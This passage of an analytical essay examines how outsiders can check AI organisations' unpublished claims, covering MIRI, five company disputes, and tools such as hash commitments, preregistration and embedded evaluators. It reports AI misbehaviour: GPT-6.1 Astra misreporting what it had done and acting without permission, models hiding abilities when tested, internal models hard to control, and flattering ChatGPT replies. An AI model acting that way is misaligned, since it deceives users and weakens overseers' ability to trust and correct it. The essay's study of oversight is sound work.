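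Nobody should expect most ambitious research projects to succeed, published or not, but other researchers can learn more from a failure when the work is published. MIRI's announcement contained no technical account of the project, so they could not tell which of Soares's three explanations was right. In particular, they could not tell whether the theory was wrong and should be avoided, or whether the team had only carried it out badly and someone else might succeed with it.

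MIRI spent the next two years looking for more promising plans. Its leaders came to think that alignment researchers anywhere were very unlikely to succeed in time, and in 2024 they announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. This nearly reversed MIRI's position in 2018, when Soares was content to leave outreach to others. MIRI now mainly asks the public to accept published arguments, which critics can answer without guessing at secret research.

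### The missing tiling-agents paper

The 2018 update also claimed one definite result, a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem. Soares had not got round to writing it up. The problem is about AI systems that rewrite themselves or build successors. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that such a system needs some assurance that its later versions will keep working towards its current goals.

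Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and is designing a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's proofs in advance, so it needs to know that whatever the successor proves will be true. It can't prove this if both reason in the same consistent formal system. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system can prove "if this statement is provable here, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. The AI can avoid the problem by building a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation has to be weaker than the one before.

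Six months after the update, MIRI still listed Soares's paper as forthcoming and told readers not to confuse it with a public result by Sam Eisenstat, who had solved a version of the problem for agents that are uncertain about logic. Soares's paper does not appear to have come out since. Löb's theorem remains an obstacle for people who work on such agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the theorem makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent, and proposes two that avoid the problem.

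The missing paper is only weak evidence that Soares was wrong. He had said he was putting little time into papers, so he might well have left a correct solution unwritten. But he might also have found an error and dropped the idea, and outsiders couldn't have told the difference. Ben Pace counted the claim in MIRI's favour in 2018, a reasonable provisional judgement. Eight years later, the claim still can't count as either a success or a failure in MIRI's track record.

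An older claim also depends on unpublished material. In his early AI-box wagers, Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a person to release it, and the transcripts remain secret.

### A look at private governance documents

Outsiders occasionally get to read material that researchers never publish. Wei Dai, whose complaint had prompted Yudkowsky to outline his decision theory, heard that AI governance researchers were discussing strategy in private, partly because they feared information hazards. Dai later got access to a small sample of their documents.

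The documents all seemed to assume that developers could build a safe and competitive AGI if they invested a reasonable amount in safety. On that assumption, the main problem was to stop them from neglecting safety to get ahead. Yet technical researchers were openly discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough, and that the world would need to slow or stop AI development at some point. One reader replied that this matched their impression of governance researchers who were not closely involved in technical work.

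If Dai was right, the documents depended on an assumption that researchers in a neighbouring field could have challenged had they seen it. Thorstad's argument about pandemics was public, so his critics were able to correct it in this way. Private discussion can hide doubts as well as good arguments. Dai reported that a safety researcher had privately admitted to having little idea how their work would ever contribute to safe, competitive AI, but as far as Dai knew, the researcher had never written this publicly.

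This is weak evidence. Dai thought the sample was at least somewhat representative, but other readers could not check that and had to take Dai's word for what the documents contained. The documents were also about strategy, so readers could infer little from an error in them about whether MIRI's mathematics was sound.

### How much a few cases can show

MIRI's record looks best where someone claimed to have a specific piece of mathematics. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that he had a decision theory and outlined it a year later. Soares said in 2016 that MIRI had a significant result on logical uncertainty, and the result appeared within weeks. These two cases give outsiders some reason to believe the next such claim, but not much. If only half of an organisation's claims like these were true, two chosen at random would still both be true a quarter of the time. These two are also a biased sample,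 because people are more likely to publish results that hold up.

In both cases, publication confirmed that the work existed, but people still disagreed about its importance. Schwarz read MIRI's decision theory and still defended taking both boxes. Dewey studied logical induction and still doubted that such research would make AI safe. An outsider could reasonably believe MIRI's claim to have a theorem but be much more cautious about its claim that the theorem matters for alignment. The failure of the 2017 programme is a reason for similar caution about hopes for unfinished research, though it is a single case.

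All these claims came from a small group of colleagues, so they are little evidence of how other organisations behave. MIRI's policy has also produced very little of the data Jack Clark hoped for when he spoke to Axios, because outsiders don't know how many results MIRI withheld and so can't work out what share were any good.

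## What happened to AI companies' claims about internal results

While MIRI asked outsiders to trust its mathematics and research ideas, AI companies more often ask them to trust measurements, such as how an unreleased model behaved in a test or how much computing power a training run took. Measurements tend to become public sooner than research ideas, because a company eventually sells the model or loses its lead. In five disputes since late 2024, enough has become public to compare what a company claimed with what outsiders later learned, and to examine what it held back, why, and who doubted it.

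### Whether progress had stalled

In November 2024, news reports suggested that the leading AI companies were gaining less than before from making their models bigger. One concerned Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model that had fallen short of expectations in internal tests. Anthropic's spokesperson told TIME that "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws". Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's errors shrink as its developer adds data and computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall". He was replying to Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, who had warned of a wall since 2022 and thought AI had now hit it.

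Neither company published measurements to back this up. The obvious ones to publish were loss curves, which track how well each new model predicts text. Companies guard them closely because the curves reveal how good their data, model designs and algorithms are, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 explained in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

People's interests didn't settle the dispute, because both sides had a stake in it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if the company couldn't produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the gains from bigger models had plateaued, but his new company had less computing power than its rivals and stood to benefit if size stopped mattering. Even the leak about Orion was hard to interpret, because a model could disappoint people at the AI companies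 and still be a large advance. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, told TIME that people he had spoken to at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AI to be writing doctoral theses by then.

OpenAI published its loss curve two years later, in November 2026. Anthropic followed in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). The curves cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. They leave out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving well.

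Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. So pretraining was improving slowly when Marcus said that AI seemed to be stuck, and the improvement sped up fifteen months later.

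The doubters were right in one respect, though, because reinforcement learning achieved more in that period than a bigger pretrained model did. OpenAI released Orion in early 2025 as GPT-4.5. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives scores for several OpenAI models on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4o scored 127 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. But o1 scored 142.5 with almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, and o3 scored 149 despite a higher pretraining loss than GPT-4.5. OpenAI announced o3 a month after Altman's post, so he may already have seen its results.

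Altman's claim has therefore held up well if "wall" means an end to progress in AI. Anthropic's claim was narrower, and the new data can't confirm it because a scaling law relates loss to computing power and data, while the published curves plot loss against time.

### ChatGPT and mental health

On 14 October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems among ChatGPT's users and would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations with it. He gave little evidence of the mitigation. Some users had developed delusions or killed themselves after long exchanges with the chatbot, and one family was suing the company over the death of their teenage son.

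OpenAI released figures on 27 October. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) compares an updated GPT-5 with earlier models, using guidelines the company developed with clinicians to define good and bad replies.

| Problem | Users showing possible signs in a given week | Fall in the rate of bad replies in recent live traffic | Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated test score, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 |
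|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people.

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's product safety team, responded the same week in a New York Times essay that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He thought users deserved more than the company's word, and that if OpenAI was ready to bring back erotica, it should prove it. He called the figures a small step and complained that they lacked the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. That complaint was fair for the numbers of users in distress, which OpenAI gave for only one period, but less fair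 for the chatbot's replies, which OpenAI compared with those of earlier models.

Those comparisons are also incomplete. OpenAI reported how far the rate of bad replies had fallen in live traffic, but not the starting rate. A 65 per cent cut could mean a drop from 10 per cent of these conversations to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversations, but it doesn't explain leaving out the starting rate. OpenAI did warn that such conversations are rare and that small changes in method could alter its estimates.

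The improvement in the automated test scores is the easiest to overestimate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models are equally good, and each fails in a random 10 per cent of conversations. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0 and the second about 90. OpenAI's tests were probably less lopsided, but some of the jump from 27 to 92 per cent may come from how the company chose the cases.

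The clinicians' ratings, which don't depend on an automated grader, also show a substantial improvement. However, any two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They were also comparing the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than the GPT-5 version used for the live traffic figures.

"Mitigated" was a reasonable word for a reduction of this size. The figures don't show whether the remaining risk was low enough to allow erotica, the decision Adler objected to. He also pointed out that OpenAI had released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT that spring without testing for flattery, though a test would have cost less than $10. Even honestly reported test results can leave out an important problem if the company didn't test for it. Adler wanted regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, but OpenAI warned that its future measurements might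 not be comparable with these.

### Claude Mythos and the undisclosed flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in a dangerous ability, finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Much of its evidence was the unpatched flaws whose details Carlini and colleagues had withheld.

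Critics objected at once. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted one who thought it "smells overhyped" because Anthropic was announcing a powerful model that others couldn't evaluate. The critic didn't doubt all the results, but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Others accused the media of exaggerating. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had made a video about the model, replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and put the chance that the model's cyber capabilities had been overstated at 50/50.

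The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to test the model directly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up from earlier models and reported significant improvement on multi-stage simulated attacks. But, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit, AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems.

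In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed all the public evidence Epoch could find, and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called its equal, was about three months ahead of the trend.

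Epoch AI also explained why the sceptics had seen so little difference. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Other tests were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher. Several of the new index's scores come from the companies' own reports, so it is not fully independent of them. But AISI supplied some of the others. In one of its simulated attacks, Mythos completed the whole sequence in three of ten attempts, while no other model completed it.

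Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a major advance in finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder. The security start-up AISLE said that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unprompted. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, but other AI tools had already searched the code, so there may have been little left to find.

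Half of Anthropic's claim has therefore held up well, and the other half is unresolved. Publishing all the secret flaws probably would not have resolved it, because they would have shown that Mythos could find many flaws, but not whether an older model with the same budget would have found them too. Comparing the two models on already repaired flaws could have addressed that without endangering anyone.

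### When the news is bad for the company

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within days or weeks. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a model over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and at asking permission before pushing ahead with tasks, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

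OpenAI didn't publish the test scores, so outsiders know that the model got worse but not by how much. Unusually, nobody seems to have seriously disputed the claim, partly because it appeared to go against OpenAI's interests. Ray (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had earlier described the model as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science.

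American courts use a similar principle. They normally exclude hearsay, but one exception covers a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it. Such a statement is strong evidence because people would rarely make it if it were false.

The standard objection is that companies benefit from raising the alarm, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that it's extremely powerful. Suppose an outsider gives a 0.2 probability that a model has serious alignment problems. If the company would cancel the release and blame such problems half the time when they were real, and only 2 per cent of the time when they weren't, its announcement should raise the probability to 0.86. If publicity makes a false alarm five times as likely, the probability rises only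 to 0.56, which is much lower but still well above the original 0.2.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of danger the company describes. Anthropic's warning about Mythos advertised a skill that security firms would pay for. OpenAI's announcement described a model that misreported its own actions, which is a serious defect in a product meant to work unsupervised and seems unlikely to attract customers. OpenAI also gave up a launch, which is a bigger sacrifice than issuing a warning.

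GPT-6.1 Astra probably did do badly in OpenAI's alignment tests. A company might blame safety for dropping a model that was disappointing or too expensive to run, and OpenAI said its next models would be more capable anyway. But the Journal reported that Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, which makes a commercial failure less likely.

If a company's tests never stop a release, outsiders learn very little when a model passes them. OpenAI had recently turned down another model when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its approval of Astra carries more weight. It would carry less weight if OpenAI had trained Astra to pass those particular tests, which outsiders can't rule out.

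Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. It said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees who say this in private gain less from publicity than their employers do, though many own shares. The most worried employees may also be the most willing to talk to a reporter. Axios also reported that some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

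Ten days later, outsiders could check part of this report. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. OpenAI's curve also included an unreleased model. So the companies had stronger unreleased models, as Axios had said. The charts don't show whether anyone had trouble controlling them, which was the more worrying claim.

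Kaplan also admitted in the post that Anthropic, which has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, as 凤凰网科技 reported. The charge that companies raise alarm to attract business hardly applies here, since admitting to faulty training does little to make a company look impressive. But Kaplan was also arguing against an OpenAI proposal to limit pretraining loss, partly because companies might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considered riskier. The admission supported that argument, so it wasn't purely against Anthropic's interests.

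### How much computing power Claude needs

Kaplan also said that outsiders' public estimates of how much computing power companies use for training had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported his main claim, that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning, but didn't publish a number for each model. Exact numbers would help competitors work out how efficient its methods are.

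Outside estimators have little information. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov explained an earlier guess that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The guess depended on assumptions about the type of arithmetic, how efficiently the chips ran, and how much text Anthropic had used for a model of a given size. After Kaplan's post, Nesov accepted Anthropic's word, changed all of these assumptions, and roughly halved the estimated number of chips.

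This was reasonable because a company can hardly be mistaken about roughly how much computing power it used, whereas it can easily misjudge whether a model is deceptive. An outright lie would also be risky, since many employees know the true figure. The greater danger is that readers will overlook the claim's exact wording. Nesov pointed out that it covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Someone who remembers only that Claude takes little computing power to train could be wrong about the models that matter most.

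Published spending figures don't reveal the cost of any one training run. Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total also includes computing power for experiments and for serving customers.

Anthropic's interests are mixed. The claim makes its researchers look efficient, but it also suggests to rivals that they could build strong models with less hardware. The claim also matters for regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California adopted the same threshold in a 2025 law. If models below that threshold can be among the best in the world, the threshold no longer identifies the models that legislators were worried about. backslashN drew a similar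 conclusion about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

None of these five disputes involved a company answering an academic paper on safety. The doubters were mostly commentators, a former employee and independent forecasters. Companies seem to have little need to answer such papers in public, since they can ignore them or publish their own studies. A somewhat closer example is Anthropic's internal estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. Readers of a blog post by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, thought Anthropic had a lot to clarify about the estimate, and one was surprised that the company had given one at all. But they were asking for better data, and Anthropic was not using the estimate to rebut anyone's study.

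### Why mathematical proofs are easier to trust

Companies have also used unreleased models to produce results that outsiders accepted almost immediately. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI released papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the possible shapes of spaces. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that the main result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two weeks earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. At 17 million lines, it was far too long for anyone to read, but the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

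A reader of such a proof needs to trust the relatively small program that checks it, and to make sure that the theorem as written in Lean means what mathematicians think it means. Beyond that, it doesn't matter whether the company has a financial interest in the result, keeps the model secret, or failed a thousand times before finding the proof. In an experiment, by contrast, one success is much weaker evidence if the company leaves out 19 failures.

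Alignment results have no certificate like this, partly because nobody has written down exactly what to prove. The Riemann hypothesis has a precise meaning in Lean, while the claim "This model does not deceive its users" has no such meaning. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Researchers can prove narrow facts about some neural networks, for example that a tiny change to a picture won't alter how the network labels it, but these properties are far simpler than honesty.

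Alignment claims are also hard to test because they cover every situation the model might meet, and a test covers only some of them. If a model behaves well in 3,000 random tests, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean a million failures in a billion conversations. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but Adler noted that some models already recognise when someone is testing them and hide their abilities.

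A proof is also complete once it's written down, whereas an alignment result describes a model that the company still controls. To publish the whole experiment, the company would have to give outsiders the model or let them test it.

It's easier to prove that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. One authentic record of GPT-6.1 Astra lying to a user about its work would show that it can deceive, no matter how many honest conversations OpenAI had left out. Some claims about Mythos can be checked in a similar way, since anyone who has an attack program can run it and see whether it breaks into a test machine. No single record could show that a model will never deceive anyone, so outsiders have more reason to ask how a company did its tests when the results are reassuring.

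## Ways to check a claim without publishing the evidence

An insider can support a claim about an AI model's honesty with more than their word, without making all the evidence public. Outsiders still can't check the claim the way a computer checks a proof. The insider can show the evidence to a few people who promise secrecy, prove that a document existed on a certain date, announce a prediction before running a test, or let outsiders work inside the organisation. Cryptographers have long dealt with this problem, because governments have often asked people to trust ciphers while refusing to explain their designs.

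### Confidential review

In 1993 the US government wanted people to encrypt their phone calls with the Clipper chip, which gave the police a way to recover the key. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret, so critics suspected a hidden weakness. The government invited five outside experts to study the design and report their conclusions publicly. They heard briefings at the NSA, read the agency's own evaluations and ran some tests. Within weeks they reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking Skipjack.

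Anyone could check one of the reviewers' conclusions without seeing the cipher. Skipjack used an 80-bit key, and the existing standard cipher used a 56-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every key would take 2²⁴ times as much computing, or about 17 million times. The reviewers assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months. Twenty-four halvings take 36 years, so they estimated that breaking Skipjack by brute force would cost as much in 2029 as breaking the older cipher cost in 1993. The public still had to trust the reviewers' claim that no shortcut existed.

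The government declassified Skipjack in 1998. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found a shortcut for breaking a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling. Nobody has published a comparable attack on all 32, so the reviewers' conclusion has held up, though by a margin of only one round.

Clipper's best-known flaw was in how the chip checked the data that let the police recover a key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge this data. The check used a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a forger could keep trying until one passed. The experts' interim report had covered only the cipher, not this check. The organisation decides what a confidential review examines, so outsiders need to know the review's scope.

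The older 56-bit cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), had caused a similar dispute in the 1970s. IBM designed it with advice from the NSA, and neither would explain how they had chosen the eight substitution tables at its core. Critics, including Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford, worried that the tables might hide a back door. In 1990 Biham and Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. They kept their criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers.

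IBM therefore had good reasons for its choice of tables and for keeping those reasons secret. But Diffie and Hellman had also objected that the 56-bit key was too short, and that objection didn't depend on secret information. In 1977 they estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. Someone would have been right to trust the designers about the tables but not about the key length.

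Alignment researchers have seldom used this kind of review to check a secret argument. The clearest example is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of logical induction.

### Publishing a fingerprint

A hash commitment lets an insider prove later that a document existed on a certain date without showing it to anyone now. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has a file can compute its fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint or to find a second file with the same fingerprint.

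An insider with a secret argument can write it in a file, add a long random string, and publicly post the file's cryptographic fingerprint. Once the argument is safe to release, the insider publishes the whole file, and readers check that its fingerprint matches the one posted earlier. The random string matters when the content is easy to guess. If the file contained only "yes" or "no" without the string, a reader could compute both fingerprints and see which one the insider had posted.

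If Yudkowsky had published a fingerprint of his decision theory in 2008, when he said it was too long to include, readers of his 2009 outline could have confirmed that he already had it then. They would still have had to judge whether the theory was any good, because a fingerprint proves only a text's date and exact wording.

An insider can also abuse commitments by posting one fingerprint for a document predicting that a safety method will fail and another for a document predicting that it will work, then opening only the one that turned out right. To prevent this, the insider has to list all their commitments in one place and promise to open every one by a set date. Readers can then count any unopened ones against the insider. This doesn't help with an argument that will always be too dangerous to release.

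In April 2026, Anthropic used hash commitments for some of the software flaws that its Mythos model had found. It published fingerprints of the documents it was withholding until the flaws were patched. The fingerprints prevent the company from later adding flaws to its list or improving its account of them, but they don't show how many false alarms the model raised.

Paul Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes using fingerprints to test what AI models know about dangerous subjects. An ordinary benchmark comes with an answer key, which nobody should publish if the questions are about making biological weapons. Instead, experts publish each question with only a fingerprint of its answer. A developer asks the model the question, computes the fingerprint of its reply and checks whether it matches the published one. Using a slow hash function increases the computation an attacker needs to guess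 answers by trying thousands of possibilities. The scheme suits questions with one short, exact answer, since a nearly right reply produces a completely different fingerprint. The developer also has to trust the experts that the hidden answer is correct.

For formal mathematics, cryptography offers a stronger check than fingerprints. Manuel Blum showed in 1986 how someone could convince others that they had a proof of a theorem without revealing the proof. In principle, MIRI could use this method for the tiling-agents result that Soares never published, if MIRI could state the theorem precisely enough for a computer. The method doesn't work for most arguments about alignment because they are written in ordinary prose.

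### Predicting the result before the test

A company that reports one successful test may have run 20. If it names the test beforehand, a success is much stronger evidence, because a single test is less likely to succeed by chance than at least one of 20.

Medical researchers have used registration for this purpose for decades. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) compared large government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance. Other changes may explain part of the fall, since ordinary treatment also improved and left new drugs less room to help. But the difference is large, and researchers in the earlier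 trials had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data.

An AI company could follow the same steps. It would write down which model it will test, how many times, how it will score the answers, and what score would count as failure. It could publish this plan or, if the plan is sensitive, a fingerprint of it. After the test, it would report the outcome, whatever it was.

However, a drug trial takes years and a test of an AI model may take minutes, so a company could privately run 20 tests and register only the one it knows the model will pass. The company can reduce this suspicion by registering the prediction before it finishes training the model. It would also have to keep the test out of the training, because a model can learn to pass a particular test without becoming any more honest. Readers can't confirm that the company did either of these unless someone inspects its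 records.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, citing as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic announced the following month that a METR team had started work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their findings. Anthropic gave them equipment and office space but kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

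Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with a separate subject. OpenAI lets them publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They will see the written reasoning that models produce before answering and many records from earlier tests. Transluce can ask for more and OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce may publicly list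 the refused requests.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the terms for the other assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
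|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models and safety practices, with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine controls during training, testing and internal use | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and possibly the systems that monitor models | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
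| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

These terms are better for outsiders than those in the contract extracts OpenAI released in 2025, which required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Transluce has editorial control of its report and isn't taking payment. But it isn't allowed to publish results about internal-only models, and outsiders have no other way to get those results. Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group with authority over the company will see them.

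Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It describes the pilot as a first step and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

### What evaluators have found

OpenAI's new assessors have barely begun, so the best evidence about this method comes from METR's work at Anthropic, some of which started before the six staff moved in. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report that judged the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research to be very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in a small staff survey that was part of the evidence. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied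 only on the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR's November assessment found a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both versions. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate as far as anyone knows, but a reader could have concluded from it that the speed-up was well short of double.

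METR then made its own estimate of a related quantity, how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Most of the team thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the increase by October.

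Readers can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers what they have to take on trust. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on commercial grounds.

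An embedded evaluator therefore replaces trust in the company with trust in the evaluator, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is independent. A month before Anthropic announced the terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges noted that METR has few staff and that some of them, by METR's own account, have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared office that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges added that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

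METR's two critical findings are evidence that it doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic wants to hear. They don't resolve the point about authority, since a company might tolerate mild criticism but withdraw access over something worse. METR's methods also depend on the company being fairly honest. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, it had to accept many of the company's answers in good faith, and it warned that its practices would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

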